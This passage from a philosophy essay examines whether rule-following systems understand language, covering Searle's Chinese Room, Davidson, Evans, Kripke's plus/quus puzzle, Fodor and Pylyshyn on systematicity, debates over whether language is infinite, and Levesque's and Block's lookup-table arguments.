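McCarthy used the same approach to defend the systems reply. Computers often run a program, called an interpreter, that carries out another program's instructions. He compared the person who has memorized the rules to an interpreter. He called the person's usual personality Man1 and the personality that results from following the rules Man2. In his view, Man2 knows Chinese although Man1 does not. McCarthy joked that if people ordinarily ran several mental processes at once, we might have to say that "Searle3" wrote the paper although Searle1 and Searle2 disagreed with it.

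McCarthy called it optional to say that the system *really* has the beliefs the scientist finds, but added that we have no better basis for attributing mental states to one another. Searle had discussed a similar point in 1980, saying that the question is what we attribute to other people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. McCarthy's scientist could give us excellent evidence about how the system is organized, but we can count this as evidence of understanding only if we have some reason to think that a system organized that way understands.

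### From general procedures to understanding

A critic who holds that understanding Chinese consists in having the right general procedures must specify which procedures count. Searle says his adding machine understands nothing, and the machine that adds 1 has a general procedure for numbers of any length.

A critic might answer that the adding machine can't do anything else with its numbers, such as split a restaurant bill, notice that a total is absurd or explain what addition is for. This is a plausible account of what is missing, but it depends on connections between abilities. A machine could have many such connections and still accept only short questions, and the adding machine accepts numbers of any length without having any. These connections are a better reason than unboundedness to attribute understanding, but someone who defends the understanding argument this way still has to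 explain why a system with enough of them would understand its symbols instead of merely using them correctly.

Alternatively, general procedures might be good evidence of understanding without being understanding themselves. Searle partly agrees. He says it would be rational to attribute mental states to a robot that behaved like a human being over a wide range of situations, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we should withdraw the attribution if we discovered that a formal program accounted for the robot's behaviour.

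Learning how something works does not always give us a reason to withdraw such a judgement. A complete account of the neurons that make a woman say "I'd like some tea" would not show that she doesn't want any. Searle would reply that her neurons cause her to have desires, whereas a program only moves symbols. He would then have to show that moving symbols in the right way cannot also produce mental states. The ignorance of the person in the room does not establish this for the whole system.

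Searle says that brains produce understanding through their specific "causal powers", and that other materials might have equivalent powers. But in 1990 he wrote that science was largely ignorant of how brains produce mental states. He therefore could not say what a brain has that the room's system lacks, other than the understanding itself.

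## Whether a speaker has a rule or a list, 1965 to 1988

Searle and his critics argued about whether a general procedure is enough for understanding. Philosophers of language asked how anyone could tell whether a speaker has a general procedure or only a long list. Most of them were thinking about people rather than machines, and they started from the fact that children learn languages that have no longest sentence.

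### Davidson on languages that people can learn

In *Theories of Meaning and Learnable Languages* (1965), the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) argued that people can learn a language only if it has a finite number of basic meaningful parts. If the meaning of every sentence depends on a finite stock of words and rules, someone who has learned the stock can work out what any sentence means. This explains how "an infinite aptitude can be encompassed by finite accomplishments". Without such a stock, however many sentences someone learns, there will be others whose meanings do not follow from what they have learned, so they will never finish learning the language.

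Davidson said that this argument relies on the empirical assumptions that each new word or rule takes some time to learn, that people die, and that they do not suddenly gain the ability to grasp meanings without any rule.

He used the argument to reject several theories of meaning, including some theories of sentences about beliefs. If a theory treated "thinks that it is raining" as a single unbroken predicate, like "snores", it would have to treat "thinks that Bob says that it is raining" as another, and so on without end. A child would then have to learn infinitely many unrelated predicates.

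The usual way to avoid this is *compositionality*, the principle that the meaning of a whole expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. It is one explanation of *productivity*, the ability to produce and understand new sentences without a fixed limit. The seven-rule grammar for sentences such as "Ann thinks that Bob says that it is raining" needs only seven statements about meaning. Six give the meanings of the three names, the two verbs and "it is raining". Under the seventh, a name followed by a verb, "that" and a sentence means that the named person thinks or says what the sentence expresses. Someone who knows these seven statements can understand a sentence of any depth.

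Many philosophers have read Davidson as proving that natural languages are compositional. Pagin (2019), in *Compositionality in Davidson's Early Work*, finds two gaps in the argument on that reading. First, it assumes that a natural language has infinitely many sentences with different meanings, which nobody can observe directly. Second, an infinite number of sentences would not be enough to show that a language is compositional. If a sentence's meaning depended only on whether it had an even or odd number of letters, the language could have infinitely many sentences but only two meanings, and anyone could learn it quickly.

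The other gap is that a language can be learnable without being compositional. Suppose that "sofa" and "couch" mean the same, but that "big" means "large" before a noun with an even number of letters and "small" before a noun with an odd number. The rule is easy to learn. But "big sofa" would describe a large sofa and "big couch" a small one, so the meaning of a phrase would depend on the spelling of its words as well as their meanings. Learning a language requires only some finite method for working out meanings, which need not be compositional.

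Davidson said in 1999 that he had always taken compositionality as given. Pagin concludes that Davidson was arguing for the more modest claim that a theory of meaning has to show how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. *Davidson on learnable languages* (1978) argues that Davidson had not shown even that we need such a theory to explain how people learn a language or understand new sentences.

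A very large finite language gives nearly as good a reason as an infinite one to think that people learn parts and ways of combining them. The seven-rule grammar produces about 4.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> sentences with a depth of twenty or less. Learning them separately, at one sentence per second, would take about 139 million years.

### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

The British philosopher Gareth Evans (1946–1980) thought that the difference between a list and a set of rules matters even in a tiny language. His example, from a paper published in 1981, is a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "John is bald", so the language has 100 sentences. Wright (1986) discusses the example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project*.

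One can describe the meanings of these sentences with a list of 100 entries or with 21 statements: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one saying that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to the person named. Each sentence has the same meaning under both descriptions. Two speakers, one with the list and one with the rules, could therefore agree about every sentence, and nobody could tell from a conversation in the language which speaker had which.

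Evans held that the two speakers still really differ, because what they say has different causes. The speaker with the list has 100 separate states, one for each sentence, while the speaker with the rules has about twenty, one for each word. Two of these word states help explain how the second speaker understands any given sentence, and each state helps explain ten sentences. The difference shows up when the speakers learn, forget or change their minds.

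| What happens | Speaker with a list | Speaker with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learns 19 well-chosen sentences | Understands those 19 | Understands all 100 |
| Loses what is stored for one item | Loses one sentence | Loses ten sentences if the item is a word |
| Discovers that "John" names someone else | Has to correct ten entries | Has to correct one entry |

The 19 sentences could be the ten that join "John" to a predicate and the nine that join "is bald" to a name other than "John". They contain every word, so the speaker with the rules can work out the other 81 sentences from them.

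Evans suggested that the way a speaker learns and loses sentences would be strong evidence of whether the speaker has a rule or a list. Suppose an illness leaves a speaker unable to understand exactly the ten sentences that contain "John". If the speaker had a list and lost ten entries at random, the chance of all ten sharing a word would be about one in 870 billion. Such evidence can come from a small, finite language, but it requires more than a transcript of what the speaker said on one occasion.

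Patterns of loss do not settle whether a speaker has a rule or a list, however. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020) recounts a case imagined by the philosopher Martin Davies, in which a speaker has the full list stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive. If the nutrients travel along the rows and columns, a blocked supply can wipe out every sentence with the same name or the same predicate. The speaker then loses sentences in the same pattern as someone with rules, but because of how the nutrients reach the cells rather than what the cells store.

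Davies therefore looked at how speakers revise their understanding. If this speaker discovers that "John" names someone else, the shared nutrient supply will not correct the ten cells. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* asks why there could not be a similar trick for revision. Perhaps there could, but each kind of evidence still rules out some kinds of list. A list that imitated rules in learning, loss and revision would need so many connections between its entries that it would be hard to say why it was still only a list.

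Wright accepted that such data would be highly significant but doubted that they would show as much as Evans wanted. They might show that a single brain state is involved whenever a speaker understands a sentence about John. But one could report this by listing the 100 meanings and adding a note about shared causes, without saying that the state *means* John. Facts about shared causes do not by themselves explain how an internal state comes to have a meaning. Searle pressed the same question against computer programs.

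Evans did not think the speaker believes the rules, either. He contrasted belief with the habit of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn their family, or serve it to an enemy, while the rat only avoids it. A speaker's grasp of the rule for "John" resembles the rat's habit because the speaker uses it only to understand and produce sentences with "John" in them. Evans called this grasp *tacit knowledge* but said it is a different kind of state from ordinary knowledge. If he was right, evidence that a system has general rules for a language is not yet evidence that it knows those rules the way we know facts.

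### Kripke's problem about addition

Evans asked whether a speaker has a rule, while the American philosopher Saul Kripke (1940–2022) asked what makes it true that a speaker has one rule rather than another. Kripke set out the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke stressed that he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

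Suppose that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. As Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, tells the story, a "bizarre" sceptic then asks why you are so sure that the answer isn't 5. Perhaps in the past you used the plus sign for a different function, called *quus*:

- If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*.
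- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.

Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 (57 × 57) sums that use only the whole numbers from 0 to 56. Having done more sums would not help, because the sceptic could replace 57 with a number larger than any you have met. Kripke observes, in a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that in the past he gave himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function.

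Kripke asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus rather than quus, though nobody seriously thinks that people mean quus. If there is no such fact, then nobody means anything by the plus sign, and the same reasoning applies to other words. In Kripke's example, "table" might have meant "tabair", which covers any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower and any chair found there.

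Explaining one rule by another postpones the sceptic's problem. You might answer that you learned a method of adding, not a set of examples. You add in columns, or you count out two heaps of marbles, put them together and count the result. But you also learned "count" and "carry" from a finite number of examples, so the sceptic can say that by "count" you meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps.

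Another answer is that what you mean depends on your dispositions, or what you would say if someone asked. You would say 125, not 5. Kripke objected that your dispositions are finite, like your past, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. He also objected that you are disposed to make mistakes. If you often forget to carry, your dispositions fit a function that gives your wrong answers. But we want to say that you mean addition and sometimes get it wrong, so the meaning has to determine what you *should* say.

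The distinction between competence and performance suggests the reply that you would give the right answer to every sum if you had unlimited memory and time and made no slips. Kripke objected that nobody knows what a person with an enormously enlarged brain would do, and that such a person might go mad. If we stipulate that they would go on doing what they had always intended, we assume the intention we were trying to explain.

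The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) thought this asked too much. Physicists use laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would happen if a gas really were ideal, and he saw no reason to hold psychologists to a higher standard. This is a good defence of idealization as a scientific practice, but it leaves open why the right idealization of a person who makes mistakes is someone who adds perfectly rather than someone who makes the same mistakes for ever.

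We can also look at how a person arrives at the answers, as Evans recommended. Someone who follows quus needs something in their brain that detects when a number reaches 57. If psychologists found that people add in columns and have no such check, this would count strongly against quus in its simple form. The six-line machine that adds 1 likewise has no instruction that mentions a particular number. But this approach works only within the range where the mechanism runs properly. Other rivals to plus differ from it only for numbers too long for any brain or computer to handle, and inspecting the mechanism would not rule them out unless we had already decided what counts as a breakdown.

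Some philosophers deny that plus and quus are equally good candidates for what a person means. David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties and functions are more natural than others, which makes them better candidates. Kripke had already rejected a simple appeal to simplicity, saying that it might help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact but could not create the fact. Lewis's version avoids this objection because it makes naturalness part of what fixes meaning, but it requires us to accept that some functions are objectively special. Others reply that meaning addition is a basic fact about a person, which we cannot explain in terms of anything else. Kripke called a similar suggestion desperate, though every explanation has to leave something unexplained.

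The solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein starts from the concession that no fact about an individual, considered alone, determines whether that person means addition. A community counts a child as meaning addition once the child's answers agree often enough with everyone else's. The practice works because people generally do not answer 5. Critics object that a community, too, has done only finitely many sums.

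Kripke applied the problem directly to machines. A real calculator has a finite number of parts, which can melt or jam. When it gives a strange answer, we say it has broken down, not that it has correctly computed some stranger function, because we know what its designers wanted it to do. If the designers are people, the sceptic can ask what makes it true that they meant addition.

The problem therefore gives no special reason to deny that machines follow rules. If a finite set of examples cannot make it true that a computer program has learned addition, it cannot make it true of a seven-year-old either. Anyone who thinks the child means addition but the program does not has to point to some other difference, such as the child's place in a community. The problem also limits the argument that a machine understands language because its rules cover unboundedly many cases. No finite test can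 establish that a system has a rule for every case, and it is unclear what further fact would make it true that it has one.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on productivity

In the 1980s many psychologists became interested in *neural networks*, also called connectionist models. A network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network learns through small changes to the connection strengths, which are its only lasting memory. It has no separate list of symbols and no written rules.

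In 1988, Fodor and the Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the mind could not be a network of this kind. They defended what they called the classical view, that thinking operates on structured symbols, much as a Turing machine does. They accepted that the brain might be a network at a lower level, as long as the network served as hardware for a classical system.

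Their first argument was from productivity. People can think indefinitely many thoughts but have finite brains, so thoughts must be built from a finite stock of parts. Such a thinker also needs memory that can grow without changing the program. Giving a Turing machine more tape leaves its instructions unchanged, but adding units to a network changes how its units are connected, which makes it a different machine. This objection holds for a network with no storage outside itself. A network that could write on paper and read it back could gain memory without changing its connections, much as a Turing machine uses a tape to extend the memory of the finite-state device that follows its instructions.

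David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two psychologists who did much to develop these networks, had already rejected the premise. In a 1986 passage that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, they denied that such unlimited capacities are "of the essence of human computation". Their evidence was the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Like Chomsky's phrase about the boy whom the students recognized, it is grammatical (the girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man, and the man moved) but very hard to follow. A good theory should explain what people do, and people are bad at nested clauses, so a network with limited powers might be a better model of the mind than a program that handles nesting perfectly.

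Fodor and Pylyshyn, like Chomsky, attributed the difficulty to limited memory. They added that many recursive sentences are easy to understand, such as the nursery-rhyme one about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat in Jack's house. Rumelhart and McClelland would have to show that people cannot follow any recursive structure, which is false.

But the example is weaker than it looks, because the new clauses all come at the end, as in the seven-rule grammar's sentences, and a finite-state device can follow them to any length. McClelland and a colleague had suggested that a network could handle such sentences by taking in one phrase at a time. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with questions in which words that belong together stand far apart. A shorter question of the same kind is "What did the girl who sang to the children promise her friends that she would read?", where "what" is the object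 of "read", fifteen words later. A system that links only neighbouring phrases cannot handle this, but one with a fixed memory could still store the fact that "what" needs a verb. The examples show that people process structure, but not that their capacity is unlimited, so Fodor and Pylyshyn set productivity aside and looked for an argument that does not need it.

### The argument from systematicity

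The replacement was *systematicity*, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. An English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Researchers now test trained language models for this property.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. One could learn from such a book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. The objection to the phrase book is that one can learn any part of it without the rest, as with the list for Evans's language, and not that it is finite. They granted that the phrase book is a good model of learning vocabulary, since a child can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

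If "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are made of the same parts, that would explain why people who can understand one can understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts are systematic in the same way, so thoughts must also have parts. They extended the argument to animals, saying it would be odd to find a creature that could learn to pick a picture of a triangle above a square but could never learn to pick one of a square above a triangle.

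The words also have to keep roughly the same meaning from one sentence to the next, a principle called compositionality. A brown cow is both brown and a cow because "brown" means the same in the phrase as it does alone. Idioms are the exception, since someone can know what "kick" and "bucket" mean without knowing that to kick the bucket is to die.

Networks can be systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that nothing in the networks' design requires it. One can build a network that infers "John left" from "John left and Mary stayed" and from longer lists of facts, but one can just as easily build a network that makes such inferences from lists of one, three or five facts and not from lists of two, four or six. Human minds do not vary in this way, and a theory of the mind should explain why.

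The classical view has a similar difficulty. A grammar could have one class of names that appear only before the verb and another class that appear only after it, with "John" only in the first. This grammar would have parts and rules, but it would produce "John loves the girl" and not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage at which they treat the two positions so differently. That is evidence about which grammars children acquire, but it doesn't show that every system of structured symbols has to be systematic. Having parts makes systematicity possible, but something else, perhaps the way children learn, has to explain why it is so common.

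This argument is about the kind of process that occurs in a mind, and would apply even to a language with only a few hundred sentences. It also does not affect Searle's position, because the program in his room can be as systematic as a critic likes.

### Smolensky's alternative

Some supporters of networks replied that the regularities were not real. *Connectionism and the language of thought* reports that others accepted the challenge, including the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. Smolensky doubted that a word makes exactly the same contribution everywhere. Subtracting a network's representation of "can without coffee" from its representation of "can with coffee" should leave a representation of coffee. But subtracting "tree without coffee" from "tree with coffee" would leave a different one, presumably closer to berries than to ground beans. On this view, the representations of coffee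 have a family resemblance but no shared core.

Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" means the same throughout. If it stood for relations that were merely similar, the conclusion would follow only if they were similar enough, and Smolensky had not said what would guarantee that. This is a serious objection to a theory of reasoning in which every meaning shifts, but a weaker one to a theory in which "coffee" varies and "slower than" hardly does.

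Smolensky also worked out how a network could represent structure without storing a separate symbol for each part. In a small example, (1, 2) stands for John and (3, 1) for the girl, while (1, 1) stands for the role of lover and (1, −1) for the role of the person loved. The network puts someone in a role by multiplying each number for the person by each number for the role. It represents a whole sentence by adding the results.

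| Step | "John loves the girl" | "The girl loves John" |
|---|---|---|
| Lover | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| Person loved | 3, −3, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Sum | 4, −2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

Four units in a network could hold the four numbers in a sum. No single unit stands for John, but the information about him is still there. The average of the first two numbers and the average of the last two give the code for the lover. For "John loves the girl" the averages are (1, 2), the code for John, and for "the girl loves John" they are (3, 1), the code for the girl. The same multiplication and addition work for both sentences, so a network that uses this method for one can use it for the other. With two-number codes, the network can separate only two roles perfectly, so more complex sentences need more units.

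Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts are not really present in such a sum. When someone writes "John loves the girl", the word "John" is on the page and can affect what happens next. Smolensky's network contains only the four numbers, and (1, 2) appears only if something calculates it. A defender can reply that the network's later steps may depend on the information about John without first extracting it. The dispute is then about whether a part must exist separately to have effects, and observing the network's behaviour cannot settle that.

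Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, thought the original argument rested on a false assumption, since researchers had often built networks that represent structure. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma that defenders of networks still faced. A network that does not explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by running a system of structured symbols only implements the old theory. Smolensky needed his network to explain systematicity without running such a system, and critics disagreed about whether it did. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but holds that their conclusion survives Smolensky's model and others like it. By 1994 researchers had proposed quite a number of such models, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was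 generally unclear whether any met the challenge.

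## From infinite languages to very large ones, 1984 to 2014

Fodor and Pylyshyn set productivity aside because their opponents denied that people have unlimited capacities. Linguists were also starting to argue about whether languages are infinite. Kotowski and Härtl describe the claim that natural languages are infinite as "virtually ubiquitous in generative grammar". Some critics argued that languages are larger than that, and others argued that nobody knows whether they are infinite.

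### Sentences that never end

In *The Vastness of Natural Languages* (1984), the American linguists D. Terence Langendoen and Paul Postal argued that natural languages are too large for any generative grammar. English speakers can join any two sentences with "and", or any three, or any thousand. Langendoen and Postal saw no grammatical reason to limit this to finite numbers of sentences. If infinitely many sentences can be joined, English contains sentences with infinitely many words.

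It then follows that no set, however large, contains every English sentence. Ten sentences give 1,013 different conjunctions of two or more, ignoring order. An infinite set also gives more conjunctions than it has members, for much the same reason that no list can contain every set of strings. If a set contained every English sentence, it would have to contain all the conjunctions of its members, since those are English sentences too. That is impossible, because there are more conjunctions than members. A generative grammar can produce only a countable set, so no generative grammar could generate every English sentence.

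The reasoning is valid, but Chomsky's definition of a language allows only finite sentences. Langendoen and Postal thought this restriction as arbitrary as a ban on sentences of more than a million words. But a person with enough time and paper could reach the end of any finite sentence, and never the end of an infinite one. The usual idealization of a speaker with unlimited memory therefore covers every finite sentence and no infinite ones. A machine that answers questions can also ignore infinite sentences, because it would never receive the whole of an infinite question.

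### A language without clauses inside clauses

In 2005 the American linguist Daniel Everett claimed that Pirahã, a language spoken by a few hundred people in the Brazilian Amazon, has no recursion. He said its speakers do not put one clause inside another, as English speakers do in "Ann thinks that it is raining". He attributed this to a cultural preference for talking about immediate experience.

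Andrew Nevins, David Pesetsky and Cilene Rodrigues replied in 2009 that Everett's own earlier descriptions of Pirahã contained embedded clauses. They added that some of the restrictions he reported are not unusual. Pirahã does not allow one possessor inside another, as in "Hans's car's motor", and German does not allow a phrase of that form either. In 2016 Richard Futrell and colleagues searched a collection of recorded Pirahã speech and found no unambiguous examples of recursive embedding, so Everett may be right that the language lacks it.

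In 2002, Chomsky and two colleagues proposed that recursion is the core of the human capacity for language. Everett offered Pirahã as a counterexample. Defenders of the proposal answer that it concerns what people are able to learn, and that a particular language need not use all of that ability. Inference's *Fiat Recursio* argues that most popular accounts of the controversy get Chomsky's claim wrong.

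A language without embedded clauses can still be infinite, because a finite-state device can repeat a pattern any number of times without putting one clause inside another. Even if every Pirahã sentence were short, a speaker could always add another sentence to a story. A machine that converses must respond to everything said so far, so conversing in Pirahã would be as open-ended a task as conversing in English.

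### A fact or a choice of model

In *Recursion and the infinitude claim* (2010), the linguist Geoffrey Pullum and the philosopher Barbara Scholz questioned the usual argument that English is infinite because anyone can lengthen a sentence by adding a clause. The argument assumes that lengthening a grammatical sentence this way always produces another grammatical sentence. Experience supports this for sentences of ordinary length. But extending it to every length requires assuming that grammar sets no upper limit, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

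*Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) identifies a similar circular argument. Some linguists say that languages are infinite because their grammars are recursive, and some say that grammars must be recursive because languages are infinite. These claims can't be used to prove each other. The paper concludes that infinity is "not derived but a modeling choice".

Pullum favours a kind of grammar that does not force this choice. A generative grammar produces a set of sentences with a definite size. Pullum's alternative consists of statements that every well-formed expression must satisfy, such as "an article comes before its noun". These statements explain what is wrong with "dog the" without implying how many expressions there are. *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics* objects that Pullum draws theoretical conclusions from this kind of grammar too quickly.

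Pullum and Scholz also denied that creativity requires infinity. A haiku has seventeen sound units, and Japanese has about a hundred to choose from, so there are at most 100<sup>17</sup>, or 10<sup>34</sup>, possible haiku. That limit does not make haiku poets any less creative. Luuk and Luuk (2012), in *Natural language*, went further and argued that natural language is not infinite. They thought iteration, or simple repetition, could account for what people actually do with language and arithmetic.

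Treating language as infinite can still be a reasonable modelling choice. Chomsky's reason for it in 1956 was that it simplifies the description. But someone who begins an objection to Searle or Block with "language is infinite" is relying on an idealization that the other side may reject. Block did something like this when he pointed out that no human can talk for ever.

### The argument with finite numbers

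A critic can avoid the problem by replacing infinity with a very large number. If there are more possible questions than any physical object could store answers to, no physical system can answer them all from a table. A system that does answer them all must use the same instructions for many questions. This version of the procedure argument works even if sentences have a maximum length and speakers have finite lives.

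A large range of questions need not have a short rulebook. For example, 20 binary digits can encode 1,048,576 different questions. If the answer to each is yes or no, a table of the answers takes 1,048,576 bits. Short descriptions are so scarce that fewer than one in 500 of the possible tables has a description at least ten bits shorter than the table itself. Most large finite tables therefore have no useful summary, just as most infinite sets of strings have no grammar.

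A short book of instructions is possible only if the answers follow a pattern. The answers to addition problems do, and the answers in a conversation presumably do too, since people produce them with brains of limited size.

### Levesque's addition room

Levesque worked out the finite argument for a particular task in 2009. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, he challenged Searle's answer to the systems reply, in which Searle imagines memorizing the whole rulebook and still not knowing Chinese. Levesque argued that whether Searle would learn Chinese depends on the book. If he memorized an English manual of Chinese vocabulary and grammar, he would learn the language. Searle's answer requires a book that would let him produce perfect Chinese without teaching him Chinese, and Levesque doubted that there could be one.

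Nobody knows what a complete rulebook for Chinese would look like, so Levesque replaced the Chinese Room with a "Summation Room". The person inside cannot add. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum of each list.

One way to do this is with a book of ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number on the list to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until the twentieth leads to the answer. The book needs (10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>200</sup>, entries, so it could not exist in a universe with about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Leaving out most of the entries would not help, because a book with only 10<sup>20</sup> of them would have a one in 10<sup>180</sup> chance of covering a randomly chosen list.

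The other way is with a short book, more like a pamphlet, that contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four procedures:

1. Find the sum of two digits in the table.
2. Add a digit to a three-digit number by using the first procedure three times.
3. Add up a column of twenty digits, along with any carry, by using the second procedure twenty times.
4. Work through the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest. Write down the whole of the last total.

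For example, to add 7 to 195, the person looks up 7 and 5 and finds 12, keeps the 2, looks up 1 and 9 and finds 10, keeps the 0, then looks up 1 and 1 and finds 02. The result is 202. Three digits are always enough because no column can total more than 199. A complete answer takes 600 lookups, all in a table with only 100 entries.

### Has the person learned to add?

Levesque claims that someone who memorizes the short book has learned to add, not just to imitate adding. Most people learned to add in much the same way. The person may not realize that this is addition, particularly if the book uses unfamiliar symbols for the digits, but Levesque thinks they can still add, just as Bob can speak Alice's first language without knowing that it is hers.

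The short book covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, so strictly speaking the person knows how to add only those. Levesque says we call this addition as a "courtesy", because we can see that one more page would adapt the book to lists and numbers of any length. No extra page could do this for the long book. A finite task is therefore enough to rule out the table, but Levesque still relies on an unlimited range to explain why we call the short method addition.

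He tests this with a third book, whose user has a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The device has 10<sup>20</sup> entries, which Levesque thought was about the most anyone could build. To add twenty numbers, the person consults it repeatedly and keeps track of the carries. Levesque counts this as addition, in a number system with ten billion digits instead of ten. But adding only two ten-digit numbers would take a single lookup, and Levesque would not call that adding. Whether the table is part of a procedure or a substitute for one therefore depends on the task.

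Levesque argues that anyone who cannot look up sums has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together, and that we would call any such method addition, however devious. He compares a fast method of multiplication that Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published in 1962, which is very different from the one children learn but is still multiplication. The school method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for two *n*-digit numbers, while theirs takes about *n*<sup>1.585</sup>. For thousand-digit numbers, this reduces a million steps to roughly 57,000, ignoring constant factors.

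Levesque is right about addition if "knowing how to add" means being able to work out sums by a general method. But someone can follow the short book, or the six-line machine's instructions, without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers. We can say that this person knows how to add but doesn't understand what they are doing.

This gap matters more for Chinese. Levesque says he does not need to distinguish between knowing how to speak a language, understanding what people say and being intelligent. Searle does need to, because he accepts that the person in the room can follow a general method for producing Chinese answers and denies only that the person understands those answers. Levesque argues that if something as simple as addition cannot be faked, Searle must explain why Chinese would be easier to fake. This is a fair challenge to anyone who pictures the rulebook as a table. But any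 method of working out sums from the digits of the numbers counts as addition almost by definition, and Levesque has no comparable reason to say that any method of producing fitting Chinese replies counts as understanding Chinese.

Levesque compares the long book to a perpetual motion machine, while Block would reply that the book only has to be logically possible. That reply works against someone who says that adding is just giving correct sums, since the long book gives correct sums without adding. It doesn't help Searle against strong AI, which holds that *some* program is enough for understanding. A supporter can grant that looking up answers would never be enough, in any possible world, and still claim that a program more like the short book would be.

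### What a table of conversations would have to contain

McDermott asks what Block's machine would need in practice. If each of the interrogator's remarks can have up to 500 characters, chosen from the 95 on a standard keyboard, there are about 7 × 10<sup>988</sup> possible remarks, nearly all of them gibberish. McDermott reduces the number by allowing only the 10,000 most common words, plus a few invented ones and a little punctuation, which leaves about 3 × 10<sup>367</sup> remarks. There are more than 10<sup>18,000</sup> possible sequences of fifty such remarks.

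Even this leaves things out. An interrogator could arrange slashes and crosses into a picture of the figure 4 and ask what number it is, or type "Mary had a little lamb" once slowly and once quickly and ask which was which. The table would then need separate entries for different typing speeds, so McDermott assumes that the machine receives each remark all at once. The entries also have to be up to date, or the machine won't be able to answer questions about the day's news.

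The machine needs roughly 60,000 bits of memory, or less than eight kilobytes, to record which of the 10<sup>18,000</sup> or so series of remarks has occurred. It needs far more space to have a reply ready for each one. McDermott notes that the circuitry needed to produce patternless replies grows exponentially with the number of bits. A small device can therefore produce the replies only by exploiting patterns in conversation.

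He gives an example of how quickly this leads away from a table. If the interrogator says "My name is Pradeep. Remember that", the table needs one set of later replies that use the name Pradeep, and another set for every other name. Storing the name in one place and inserting it wherever a reply needs it would replace an enormous number of entries with one general instruction, but the machine would no longer be a pure table.

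Block had suggested that a machine with a few stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people. McDermott answers that nobody has realistically proposed how to shrink the table much without serious research on how people represent knowledge and use language. The answer is reasonable, but it means that ruling out the pure table does not rule out every unintelligent machine, because calculations about storage do not show that a collection of tricks would fail.

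McDermott also objects to Block's idea that people could write the table. He imagines actors who guess what the interrogator might say next and record a reply to every possibility. If they stay one remark ahead, the interrogator is really talking to the actors, with a short delay, and the same seems true if they stay two or three remarks ahead. McDermott concludes that it is still true when they have recorded replies to the entire conversation, and that such a table should not count as a machine taking the test. But the last step differs from the others, because actors who have finished the whole table no longer need to hear what the interrogator says. Block relied on this difference when he distinguished his machine from a two-way radio.

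Block can accept all of McDermott's figures and still say that the table is logically possible, because its size does not make it contradictory. But the figures make it harder to trust the feeling that such a table would obviously be stupid, since nobody can really picture it. McDermott says he does not see what difference possible worlds make.

### How long a table could last

Shieber asked whether the Turing test could reveal that a machine was using a table, without anyone looking inside it. In 2007 he compared the test to an *interactive proof*, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose a friend says they can tell two brands of cola apart. You pour one at random, out of sight, and ask which it is. Someone guessing has a one in two chance of being right each time, and less than a one in a million chance of being right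 twenty times in a row. You can make the risk of error as small as you like by repeating the test, although the result is not a logical proof.

Shieber applies this to conversation. He says a machine has a general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible series of remarks. A machine that falls short might still do well by luck, but if the interrogators pick 100 series at random, its chance of succeeding on more than three quarters of them is less than about one in 500. With 1,000 series, the chance is about one in 10<sup>27</sup>.

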